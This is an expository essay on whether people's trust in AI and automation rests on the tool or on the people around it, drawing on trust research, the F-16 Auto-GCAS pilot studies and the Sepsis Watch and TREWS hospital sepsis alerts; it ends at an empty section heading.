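# Whether trust in AI systems attaches to the tool or to the people around it

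## What it means to trust a tool or the people behind it

Much of the research on trust in artificial intelligence (AI), which spans psychology, engineering, philosophy and management, concerns what makes people willing to act on a system's output. Sometimes they rely on evidence that the system is accurate, but often they rely on their confidence in someone connected with it, such as the developer who built it, the deployer who runs it in a particular place, or a colleague who recommends it. People usually have several of these reasons at once, and it is hard to tell how much each one matters until one of them changes.

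Suppose nurses on a hospital unit use a software alert that flags patients who may be getting worse. One nurse introduced the alert, persuaded the others to try it and helped them with it for two years, but then takes a job elsewhere. The code, the threshold and the patient records feeding the software stay the same. The remaining nurses may be right to rely on the alert as much as before, since it hasn't changed, but they may need to be warier if the nurse who left used to catch its mistakes. Whatever they should do, they may in fact lose confidence in the alert, or keep it, without good reason.

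### Trust, reliance and calibrated reliance

Most of the vocabulary comes from two works. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about people at work, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, even if the truster cannot monitor or control them. The definition applies to a party whom the truster sees as acting "with volition", which fits a hospital alert poorly. Lee and See (2004) extended the idea to machines in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on pilots, plant operators and other users of automatic systems. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose.

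Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to someone or something because one expects it to do what is needed. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about it. Lee and See distinguish the two because trust is only one influence on behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A nurse whose manager demands a response to every alert relies on the alerts whether or not she trusts them. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) gives compulsory use at work as one reason people use technology from companies they distrust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers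 less than human ones, yet shifted their judgments about equally after advice from either. Surveys of attitudes are therefore a poor substitute for records of what people do.

People can rely on a system too much or too little. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of too much reliance. It drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. For too little reliance, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. Calibrated reliance applies the same idea to behaviour and means relying on a system as much as its actual reliability for the task warrants.

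Trust can be calibrated more or less finely. Lee and See call it temporally specific when it follows moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do, including changes that come from the surrounding situation. A nurse whose trust was calibrated this way would respond to a colleague's departure only if it changed how well the alert worked. That is how trust should respond, but how it does respond is an empirical question, and Everett and colleagues stress that the two can differ considerably. Engineers can build a safe and reliable system, but they cannot program trust into it, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they have, some of them irrelevant.

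### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed grounds for trust to three. Ability is the skill to get results in a particular domain, so a person may trust an analyst with a calculation but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do the trusting person good, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A person can have some of these qualities without the others. A manager may be highly skilled and known to be honest but feel no particular attachment to an employee, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake. Similarly, a kind but incompetent mentor can damage a protégé's career.

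Predictability alone is not enough for trust. An employee can be sure that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news, and so will not risk bringing any. Outside controls can also make good behaviour predictable, but Mayer and colleagues note that people may be unwilling to make themselves vulnerable once those controls are gone.

They also proposed that integrity comes to matter before benevolence. Early in a relationship, people can learn about the other party's integrity from third parties, but they know little about whether that party cares for them. Evidence of benevolence builds up later, through direct dealings. A nurse who joins the unit is at that early stage with the company that made the alert, and probably knows it only through what colleagues say.

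Lee and See applied the scheme to machines. Performance, meaning what the automation does and has done, corresponds to ability. Process, meaning how it works and whether its method suits the situation, corresponds to integrity. Purpose, meaning why its designers made it and whether people are using it as the designers intended, corresponds to benevolence. Operators take the designers' intentions into account mainly when someone has told them what those intentions were. Even trust that seems to concern only the tool may therefore include a judgment about its makers.

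Trust can also form before any contact, through reputation, gossip and formal roles. People trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. Lee and See add that trust tends to be stable when it has several grounds and can be volatile when it has only one. If so, a unit that knows its alert only through one enthusiastic colleague is likely to have less stable trust in it than a unit that has also watched the alert work and learned something about how it works.

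Trust in the tool is still partly distinct from trust in the people behind it. In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) sorted the research into trust in the technology, in the organization behind it, and in the wider structure of laws and oversight. They describe the first two as intermingled: an organization's standing affects trust in its AI, and people who lose trust in an algorithm may go on to lose trust in the organization.

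### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting software. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does, but argues that trust also requires the possibility of betrayal and a motive of either goodwill or commitment to the other person. When a lift is out of order, its users are disappointed, but it would be strange for them to feel betrayed. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies the point to hospitals, where a clinician can have goodwill towards a patient but an AI system has none. On this view, people only rely on AI. Ryan also has a practical concern, that calling a system trustworthy draws attention away from the responsibility of those who build and use it. Ryan does not object to trusting those people or their organizations.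 Most recently, Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that an informant worthy of personal trust must believe what it presents as true, and that generative AI does not have beliefs of that sort.

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, answer the goodwill view by arguing that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that a thing with a function has something like obligations. A heart ought to pump blood, and a diagnostic system ought to diagnose. They add that patients who do not trust such a system may refuse to rely on it, so telling them to rely on it without trusting it is little help. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the premise shared by both views, that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. Ferrario treats trust as a property of reliance, reflected in how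 little monitoring accompanies it. On this view, a nurse who acts on an alert without rechecking the chart trusts it more than one who rechecks every time. Ordinary usage favours these replies to the goodwill view. In one study cited by Everett and colleagues, people found it natural to say that they trust an AI, but unnatural to say that they trust the moon. The disagreement matters little for staff changes, because both camps allow that people rely on the tool and can trust those around it, a pairing that Duenser and Douglas call the "duality of trust".

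### Vouching, support work and recourse

The phrase "the people around it" is too broad to settle what should happen when one of them leaves. What these people provide can be divided into vouching, support work and recourse, though this is a working division and not one taken from the trust literature. The nurse in the example may have provided all three, perhaps in the same conversation.

Vouching for a tool means giving one's word that it is good, which others take as evidence about it. Colleagues will rely on the nurse's word only if they think the nurse's own confidence in the alert is well founded. Knowles and colleagues adopt the term "meta-trust" for this trust that another person's trust in the automation is appropriate. Because the endorsement is evidence about the alert, it remains good after the nurse leaves, as long as the software, the patients and the way the unit uses the alert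 stay much the same. If the vendor releases a new version, the old endorsement is weak evidence about it, and the unit can no longer ask the nurse to judge the new one. The nurse's reason for leaving may also be informative. A nurse who quit because the alert kept missing patients has withdrawn the endorsement, but colleagues would learn just as much if the nurse had stayed and reported the problem by email.

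Support work is the checking, filtering, explaining, tuning and repairing that people do to make a tool's output usable and correct. Suppose the nurse noticed when a loose sensor was setting off false alarms, told colleagues which warnings to double-check, and asked for a new threshold when the unit began to take sicker patients. Those colleagues only ever saw the alert with a skilled person correcting it, and their good opinion was accurate about that combination. Pritchard uses an example with the same structure in a different argument. A client knows that a tax adviser is slapdash but can rely on the adviser's work because the adviser's boss audits it regularly. If the boss retires and nobody takes over the audits, the client loses that reason for relying on the work, even though the adviser has not changed. Support work also stops when the person doing it leaves, unless somebody else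 takes it on or the unit has built it into its routines. The risk of over-reliance is greatest when colleagues did not know about the work, because they then have no cue to rely on the tool less.

Recourse is having someone who can be asked, blamed or made to put things right when the tool fails. It affects whether anyone looks into a missed patient, calls the vendor and gets the fault fixed, but not how often the alert is wrong. Ryan's argument about responsibility applies fully here, because a person or a company, unlike an alert, can answer for an error. Whether recourse survives a departure depends on who takes over. If the hospital appoints a successor with the same authority over the vendor, the staff may lose very little, just as people can trust an engineer because of the role, without knowing the individual. If the post stays empty, each error will probably do more harm, and it is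 reasonable to rely on the alert less where a mistake would be serious, even if its accuracy is unchanged.

These distinctions concern how people ought to rely on a tool, but people may not reason this way. Someone who likes and respects the nurse may trust the alert for that reason alone. This is called trust transfer, and experimenters have tried to measure it by varying who made or recommended a tool. Trust gained this way may fade when the nurse leaves, even though the evidence for the alert remains.

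### How much an endorsement weighs

A small model shows how a colleague's word can combine with experience. It is an illustration, and nobody need suppose that nurses do this sum. Treat the endorsement as if it were a number of imagined trials, n₀, in which the tool was right a share p of the time. The user then checks n real outputs and finds k of them correct. The estimated accuracy is

(n₀ · p + k) / (n₀ + n)

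and the endorsement's share of the weight is n₀ / (n₀ + n). Statisticians will recognize the average of a beta distribution after n new observations, a standard way of updating a belief about a success rate.

Say the departing nurse told a new colleague that the alert is right 95 percent of the time, and that the colleague gives this the weight of 50 trials. The colleague then checks 20 alerts and finds 16 correct. The estimate is (50 × 0.95 + 16) / (50 + 20) = 63.5 / 70, or 0.907. The colleague's own record is 80 percent, but the estimate stays above 90 because 71 percent of the weight still lies with the endorsement. If the alert goes on being right four times in five, the weight shifts slowly:

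| Outputs checked | Correct | Estimated accuracy | Endorsement's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.950 | 100% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.907 | 71% |
| 50 | 40 | 0.875 | 50% |
| 200 | 160 | 0.830 | 20% |
| 450 | 360 | 0.815 | 10% |

The important quantity is n₀, the weight the colleague gives the nurse's endorsement, which may differ from the weight it deserves. If the nurse really had followed up 50 comparable alerts, 50 is fair. If the nurse had followed up only five and was otherwise relying on enthusiasm, the fair figure is 5, and the same 20 checks give an estimate of 0.83. In that case, a colleague who used 50 expects about one alert in eleven to be wrong but should expect about one in six. The colleague overtrusts the alerts because they misjudged the nurse. Whether the nurse still works on the unit makes no difference to either figure.

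Endorsements are useful because checking takes time. In Ferrario's terms, trust lets the colleague monitor less. An alert is also harder to check than the formula suggests, because the colleague can follow up on the warnings that appeared but will not easily notice the patients the alert missed.

Another weakness of the formula is that it averages the endorsement and the experience even when they conflict. If the alert were truly right 95 percent of the time, four or more errors in 20 would turn up less than 2 percent of the time. A sensible colleague who saw that many would not just lower the estimate a little but also ask whether the nurse had been describing the same thing. The vendor may have changed the software, or the nurse may have been removing bad warnings before anyone else saw them. If the nurse was removing them, the 95 percent described the alert and the nurse together. Any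 checks made before the nurse left would have the same defect, and the remaining staff would need new ones. The formula also leaves out recourse, which affects the consequences of an error rather than its probability.

### Changing the people or changing the tool

One can find out what reliance rests on by changing either the people or the tool while keeping the other the same. The nurse's departure changes the people. If the staff then start to ignore the alert even though it is as accurate as before, their reliance depended on the nurse. The tool changes if the vendor replaces the model behind the alert while the screen, the name and the recommending nurse all stay. If the new model is worse and the staff respond to it exactly as they did to the old one, their reliance rests on people or habit rather than on evidence about the tool.

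Interpreting the result requires measuring both how much people rely on the tool and how accurate its output is in use, before and after the change. If only reliance is measured, a drop after someone leaves could be an overreaction to losing a trusted colleague or a correct response to losing the person who kept the output accurate. If reliance holds steady, the staff may have judged the tool on its merits, or they may not have noticed that it got worse. Organizations seldom collect both measurements, and they often change people and software in the same year.

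## A collision avoidance system in the F-16 and a coding tool at NASA

Researchers have studied a system whose first users knew its developers and whose later users mostly did not. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. Its first users were experimental test pilots, who worked alongside the engineers. Pilots in ordinary US Air Force squadrons began to receive it in September 2014.

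Auto-GCAS is conventional automation. It follows a procedure that engineers wrote and tested, and it does not learn from data. It is still relevant to AI because its users face a similar decision. Pilots can switch it off, so they have to decide whether to leave it on, usually before it has ever rescued them. They cannot check its calculation when it acts, and they may be unconscious. The comparison is limited, however, because a fixed procedure should keep behaving as it did in testing, while an AI model may behave differently after retraining or on unfamiliar data. Evidence about Auto-GCAS is therefore likely to stay valid for longer than evidence about an AI model.

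### How Auto-GCAS decides when to act

The system exists to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, overloaded with tasks or unconscious from high acceleration. Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe how it works in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. The software locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its path and compares that path with a profile it builds of the nearby ground. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity.

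The hard part was deciding when the system should take control. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they dislike anything that takes the controls when they are in no danger. Older systems only gave warnings, and so many were false that pilots turned the systems off. Earlier attempts to define a false alarm had used height above the ground, but the Auto-GCAS team used time. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The ratings helped the engineers spot recoveries that a pilot had begun sooner or later than intended.

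These tests showed that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. Height is a poor substitute for time because the height margin a pilot wants depends on how fast the aircraft is descending. An aircraft descending at 100 metres a second drops 150 metres in 1.5 seconds, and one descending at 200 metres a second drops 300.

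The software has to start the recovery early enough to allow for errors in the map, the sensors and its model of the aircraft's recovery, and that allowance must fit within the 1.5 seconds. Even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery reliably, so a useful warning would have to come at least half a second too early, when pilots would still regard it as a false alarm. The engineers therefore concluded that a warning alone would not work and that they had to automate the recovery. Their design principles ranked avoiding a collision third, after doing no harm to the pilot or aircraft and not impeding the mission.

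The pilots who flew those tests did support work that does not depend on their staying, because their judgment of what counts as too early is now part of the software. By contrast, the nurse who removed bad warnings by hand had to be on the unit to do it. Auto-GCAS had also gone through many changes of staff before it reached the fleet. Development began in 1984 and took 30 years, and 13 of the 15 engineers whom Niedober and colleagues surveyed had worked on it for 20 years or less.

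### Test pilots who knew the developers

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how the developers' standing affected trust. The researchers studied 15 experimental test pilots (14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65) before the Air Force fielded Auto-GCAS. All had flown with the system at least once, and their median experience of working with it was 2.5 years. Each pilot filled in an online questionnaire, and the researchers followed up on the answers in an interview of about an hour. They also watched test missions from briefing to debriefing and joined the pilots at conferences, meals and social events after work.

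Most of the pilots strongly agreed that they had good working relationships with the engineers and managers. The pilots described the team as competent people they could have honest conversations with. Pilots said this opinion of the team had raised their trust in Auto-GCAS before they flew with it.

By their own account, the pilots transferred their trust from the engineers to the system. This was not necessarily a mistake. Competent engineers are more likely to build a system that works, and pilots who could talk frankly with them had a good chance of hearing about its faults. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the pilots had evidence of the team's ability and integrity, but this was only indirect evidence about the system.

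The pilots also said they were more likely to trust a new technology when a fellow pilot presented it than when a manager or an engineer did. This is a little surprising, since the engineers knew more about how the system worked and the pilots respected them. One explanation is that a fellow pilot runs the same risks and can say from experience what it is like when the aircraft takes over and whether that gets in the way of the mission. Or pilots may simply listen more readily to other pilots, whatever those pilots know. The study can't show which explanation is right, and it gives no figures for how many pilots felt this way or how strongly. Experiments that vary a colleague's opinion while keeping the tool the same are better suited to measuring the effect.

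Word of mouth could also lower trust. Koltai and colleagues came across gossip that Auto-GCAS did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had only flown with other systems. Koltai and colleagues attribute the confusion to the military's heavy use of acronyms, the systems' similar names, the long development and possibly rumours from the project's opponents. A pilot could pass on such a story sincerely. In the model in the previous section, n₀ is the number of trials that a colleague's word is worth, and here it should be zero because the colleague had seen or heard about a different system.

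### How the test pilots' trust changed with experience

Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots to mark their initial and current trust on a graph that plotted trust against the system's capability. A diagonal line showed where the two matched. The 11 pilots who completed the task tended to start below the line, trusting the system less than its capability warranted. With experience they moved close to the line but stayed slightly under it. The pilots described this remaining caution as "healthy skepticism" and said it was part of their training.

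The graph is weaker evidence of calibrated trust than it looks. The pilots had to recall their starting point, sometimes from years before, and the capability axis showed what they thought the system could do rather than its measured reliability. A point near the line therefore means that a pilot's trust matched their opinion of the system, even if that opinion was too favourable.

The pilots' answers to another question also suggest that experience mattered. Koltai and colleagues asked them how much automation they would accept from Auto-GCAS, on a scale from 1 to 10. Almost two thirds chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The pilots with the least exposure to the system gave the lowest ratings. This is a correlation in a very small group, and the pilots who liked the system may have sought out more work on it.

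On the same kind of graph, the engineers' trust also began below the line and ended nearer to it but still under it. They told Niedober and colleagues that their first impressions had little effect on their final trust, which rested on tests showing that the system would prevent 98 percent of collisions. They also felt responsible for the test pilots' lives and said they took particular care over the data because they did not fly the aircraft themselves. If this account is accurate, the pilots' confidence in the engineers was a fairly good guide to the system, because the engineers had checked it.

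*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), a later article by several of the same researchers, gives more credit to the tool. It reports on 15 test pilots from Edwards Air Force Base in California and names the avoidance of false alarms as the main source of their trust. The other sources were the system's reliability, a display that let pilots anticipate a recovery, and a manoeuvre that resembled what pilots learn to do themselves. However, most of the questions in the online survey were about the engineers and managers, and the article leaves those answers out. It therefore shows which features of the tool mattered most to the pilots, but not whether those features mattered more than the pilots' confidence in the team.

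Pilots could trust the system and still rely on it in the wrong way. Its designers assumed that pilots would fly exactly as they had before. Three of the 15 pilots in the study by Koltai and colleagues said that having the system would change how pilots fly, and one admitted to flying lower more comfortably because of it. Some worried that pilots could use the display, on which two arrowheads move together and meet as the recovery begins, to judge how much lower they could go. A pilot who does this may be right that the system works but still rely on it too much, because its tests concerned pilots who got into trouble by accident.

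Pilots could also make the opposite error. Several said Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but did not mention benefits to themselves, and some people in the Air Force believed that good pilots do not fly into the ground. A pilot who believed this could think the system was reliable and still see no reason to leave it on.

Koltai and colleagues warn that their results may be too favourable, because the people they interviewed had helped develop and test the system. Other pilots might react differently. They add that their interviews and observations cannot establish what caused the pilots' trust.

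### Fleet pilots who did not know the developers

*AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes the Air Force's plan for a four-year field study of how operational pilots' trust in the collision avoidance system developed, with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. By February 2015, the system had already been credited with saving its first F-16, over Syria.

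Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, says in *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust* (Giardina, 2016) that fleet pilots initially disliked the idea of a collision avoidance system that takes full control of the aircraft. Lyons reports that by September 2016 the system had saved four pilots' lives and did not interfere very often. Lyons works for the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system, and so has some stake in its success. The US Navy is also to begin installing the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

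In an online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, only about 12 percent reported that the system had ever activated while they were flying. The rest had formed their opinions of it without experiencing a recovery in flight.

Those pilots still had some direct evidence, because every uneventful flight is a small test of whether the system interferes. If it activates needlessly on a share r of flights, and flights are much alike, the chance of n flights in a row without a needless activation is (1 − r)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when r is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 200 flights without a needless activation, a pilot can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/200, or 1.5 percent.

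The pilot learns almost nothing from the same 200 flights about whether the system would work in an emergency. The pilot has not observed it in one, so n in the earlier model is zero and trust depends entirely on the endorsement. A fleet pilot who expects a rescue is relying on flight tests that other people ran and on stories of other pilots' escapes. The number of lives saved is good evidence that the system can work, but calculating a success rate would also require knowing how often the system should have prevented a crash and failed.

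In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report first-year interviews with F-16 pilots about how their opinions of the system had formed and changed, including through stories and its reputation. They conclude that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. The interviews suggest that trust grew out of reliable performance, including lives saved, and that the fleet pilots shared the test pilots' healthy scepticism.

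They also tended to attribute faults to hardware problems. That can be a sensible way to keep a justified opinion of the design, because a broken sensor on one aircraft is little evidence of a flaw in the software on the others. But until someone fixes the fault, the pilot of that aircraft has less protection and should rely on the system less, whatever the cause.

For the fleet pilots, a public record of rescues, colleagues' stories and their own uneventful flights seem to have taken the place of knowing the engineers. A more formal process also preserved part of what the test pilots got from their frank conversations. Giardina describes how Lyons's team looked for cases in which the system interfered with pilots and reported those cases to the people responsible for improving it. A squadron pilot could therefore have some influence over faults without knowing anyone on the project, and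 the process can continue after the people involved leave, as long as someone keeps running it.

Knowing the developers may still affect trust. The fleet pilots differed from the test pilots in their training and the flying they did. They also first encountered the system when it was finished, and it soon saved pilots. None of these studies compares pilots who knew the engineers with equally experienced pilots who did not. The fleet's experience does show that pilots can come to trust a system without knowing its developers, even one they disliked at first.

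### An autonomous coding tool at NASA

Pilots have little choice but to trust a rescue system partly on other people's word. Software engineers can usually read and test what a coding tool produces before anything depends on it. *Trust in Collaborative Automation in High Stakes Software Engineering Work* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2021) reports a ten-week ethnography of NASA engineers who worked with an autonomous tool. The engineers' trust still came partly from the social context of their work and from the organization's processes. The processes are probably more likely than the social context to survive a change of staff.

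## Two hospital sepsis alerts and the staff who made them work

Researchers have interviewed hospital staff who worked with two AI alerts much like the one in the example of the departing nurse: Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), at a smaller hospital affiliated with Johns Hopkins University in Maryland. Clinicians at both hospitals acted on the output of a model they did not understand. At Duke, a nurse read the output and phoned the physician, while TREWS alerted the treating clinicians directly.

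### Sepsis and the accuracy of an alert

Sepsis is an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospitalizations a year in the United States, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The first steps, which hospitals call a bundle, are to take blood cultures, measure blood lactate and give antibiotics, all within three hours. Diagnosis is difficult because sepsis has no single accepted definition, and experts reviewing the same case often disagree.

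An early warning system uses a patient's records to estimate the risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Two measures of its accuracy are sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis whom the system flags, and positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. For a system that predicts sepsis, patients who develop it within a set period also count as having it.

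Suppose 1,000 adults come to an emergency department and 65 develop sepsis, about the rate Duke recorded in 2018. An alert flags 260 patients, of whom 52 develop sepsis. Its sensitivity is 52/65, or 80 percent. Its positive predictive value is 52/260, or 20 percent, so four in five of its warnings are false. Calibrated reliance on this alert would mean taking a closer look at each flagged patient but not treating all of them for sepsis.

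### From a risk score to a phone call at Duke

Sepsis Watch went into use in Duke's emergency department in November 2018. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), written by the system's developers, describes a deep learning model that estimates every hour each patient's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A tablet app shows each patient as a coloured card: yellow for low risk, orange for medium, red for high, and black for patients who already meet the criteria. At the threshold for a red card, the positive predictive value was 20 percent.

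A nurse from the rapid response team, which treats deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, monitors the tablet. For each red or black card, the nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracks the bundle on the tablet and follows up on missing steps. The nurse is not allowed to diagnose sepsis or start treatment. The hospital put a nurse in this role because an earlier automatic alert had popped up more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86 percent of the notifications.

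The black cards come from a program separate from the deep learning model. Every five minutes, it checks whether patients meet a fixed set of criteria. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) reports that about 14 patients met those criteria on an average day and about 7 were at high risk. The fixed criteria therefore produced roughly two thirds of the cases that nurses had to phone about. If the 20 percent figure held, only one or two of the seven high-risk patients would develop sepsis, and a nurse on a 12-hour shift would see fewer than one on average. Nurses would need many shifts to learn much about the model's predictions, so their experience was mostly of the service as a whole.

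The rapid response nurses and emergency physicians had rarely dealt with each other before Sepsis Watch. In the four weeks before the launch, the project team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships and communication between them. Physicians and nurses who had helped design the system promoted it to their peers as a home-grown solution. The lead statisticians and developers had little contact with frontline staff in those weeks, so most staff heard about the tool from fellow clinicians. The F-16 test pilots similarly preferred to hear about new technology from fellow pilots.

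The clinicians who promoted Sepsis Watch had some evidence for their confidence. The system had run on live data for three months before the launch, and clinical leaders had reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. But 50 cases give only a rough estimate of the positive predictive value. If 10 of those patients had developed sepsis, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 11 to 33 percent. A review of flagged patients also cannot measure sensitivity, because it leaves out the patients the system missed.

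### What the nurses and physicians thought of Sepsis Watch

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight rapid response nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019. The nurses spoke well of the system's accuracy and preferred it to their previous warning score. The physicians trusted it less. They thought it gave too much weight to some inputs, missed important cases and raised false alarms.

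The nurses and physicians had seen different evidence, so each group may have judged Sepsis Watch sensibly. One nurse, who worked in a cardiac intensive care unit, saw its successes, because many patients who arrived there from the emergency department had earlier appeared on Sepsis Watch. A physician recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch, and several calls about patients who turned out to have a flare-up of lung disease. The project team sent the nurses weekly results, while several physicians asked for feedback on cases they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught.

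An accurate alert can also be useless to the person who receives it. One physician described ordering blood cultures for a patient and getting a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The order probably helped trigger the call, because the model's inputs include tests and treatments that clinicians order when they already suspect an infection. Including them improves the model's predictions, but it also means that physicians get some calls about infections they already suspect. The physicians thought the tool would be more useful to trainees or to hospitals with less experience of sepsis.

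Physicians said a person on the phone got their attention and caused less alarm fatigue than a pop-up, but one described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". The nurses found it hard to press a physician who had never met them. "They don't know who we are, they don't really know what we do," one said, adding that it would be different if the nurses worked in the emergency department. Early on, some physicians asked whether the calls had to do with lawsuits, because they feared malpractice claims if they decided not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis.

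The nurses worked out ways to make the calls go better, such as grouping several patients into one call, avoiding shift changes and asking whether it was a good time to talk. To show that it was not a "cold call", one nurse would mention the patient's cough and the tests already ordered before asking whether the physician was thinking of sepsis. The designers had not originally asked nurses to read the chart before calling, but nurses began doing so because they expected questions. This also gave the physician a reason to listen that did not depend on knowing the nurse or trusting the model.

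Physicians sometimes relied on a prediction without trusting it. Sandhu and colleagues found that physicians reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner even when they doubted the output. That is close to the right response to an alert whose high-risk warnings are usually false. Some may also have acted because they worried about blame or expected a follow-up call.

### Repair work

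The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied Sepsis Watch through interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. In their 2020 report *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call much of what the nurses did "repair work". They argue that a new technology breaks existing social arrangements, such as who may advise whom and how information travels, and that people have to repair these before the technology can work as intended. At Duke, nurses who had not seen the patient began phoning senior physicians about a possible diagnosis. The nurses had to establish a new arrangement that physicians would accept, rather than restore the old one.

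This work took knowledge of people as well as medicine. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a summary of a talk by Elish and two Duke staff members, says that the nurses used what they knew about schedules and gauged physicians' moods by asking how they were doing. They also had to answer questions about a model that gives no reasons. The nurse practitioner Dina Sarro says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when physicians asked why the system had flagged a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue such work. If so, hospitals are also unlikely to plan for replacing the people who do it.

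Hospital managers told Elish and Watkins that sepsis care had improved dramatically. Royer's (2020) summary of their report says they asked whether the improvement came from the app or from nurses repeatedly reminding physicians about sepsis. Duke's planned clinical trial could not answer this, because it compared care before and after the whole programme began. A better test would have nurses make the same number of calls in two groups, using the model to choose patients in one and a simpler score in the other. If care improved equally in both, the hospital could replace the model with little effect on care but would need to keep the nurses.

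### TREWS and clinicians who received the alerts directly

TREWS alerts staff through the electronic health record, and no nurse screens the alerts. It prompts the physician or other treating provider to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information is available. The alert page lists the measurements behind the alert and stars the most important ones. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. TREWS had begun running in the emergency department in November 2017 and throughout the hospital in March 2018.

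None of the clinicians fully understood the model. Some thought it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the hospital's earlier alert did, when it actually learns patterns of risk from past patients. They did not see this as a barrier. They came to trust the system by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patients, and many used it because a colleague or department head had endorsed it or because they had seen how the team developed and validated it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the physician's own.

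The clinicians also valued contact with the deployment team, whose members attended staff meetings, explained the design, and adjusted the interface and the sensitivity of the alerts. One clinician said that using the tool meant "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool" and that clinicians therefore needed to understand the creators' motives. These motives are close to what Lee and See call purpose, though here the clinicians could question the designers directly.

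Henry and colleagues also report on two years of use at five hospitals, covering 469,419 patient encounters and 31,591 alerts. The system's sensitivity was 82 percent. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 percent of the alerts, though for only 53 percent within an hour, and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of those they evaluated. Where hospitals don't assign dedicated staff to the alerts, users of most such systems respond to between 6 and 45 percent of them.

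The 89 percent figure measures behaviour, but only whether clinicians responded. A physician who dismisses an alert after a glance counts the same as one who examines the patient. The clinicians who made the diagnoses behind the 38 percent figure had already seen the alert, so that figure is not an independent measure of accuracy. It also does not show that TREWS is a better predictor than Sepsis Watch, because the 20 percent at Duke was for patients who did not yet meet the criteria for sepsis, while TREWS sent alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction.

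That delay was a response to feedback from clinicians, who wanted to check an alert against the patient in front of them. Henry and colleagues think it probably helped the clinicians accept the system, though it also meant losing some of the earliest warnings. By contrast, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, calculated that its model could predict sepsis a median of five hours before it became clinically apparent. A Duke physician who got such a call often could see nothing to confirm it, and so had more need of other reasons to take it seriously.

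### What the staff provided and whether it could outlast them

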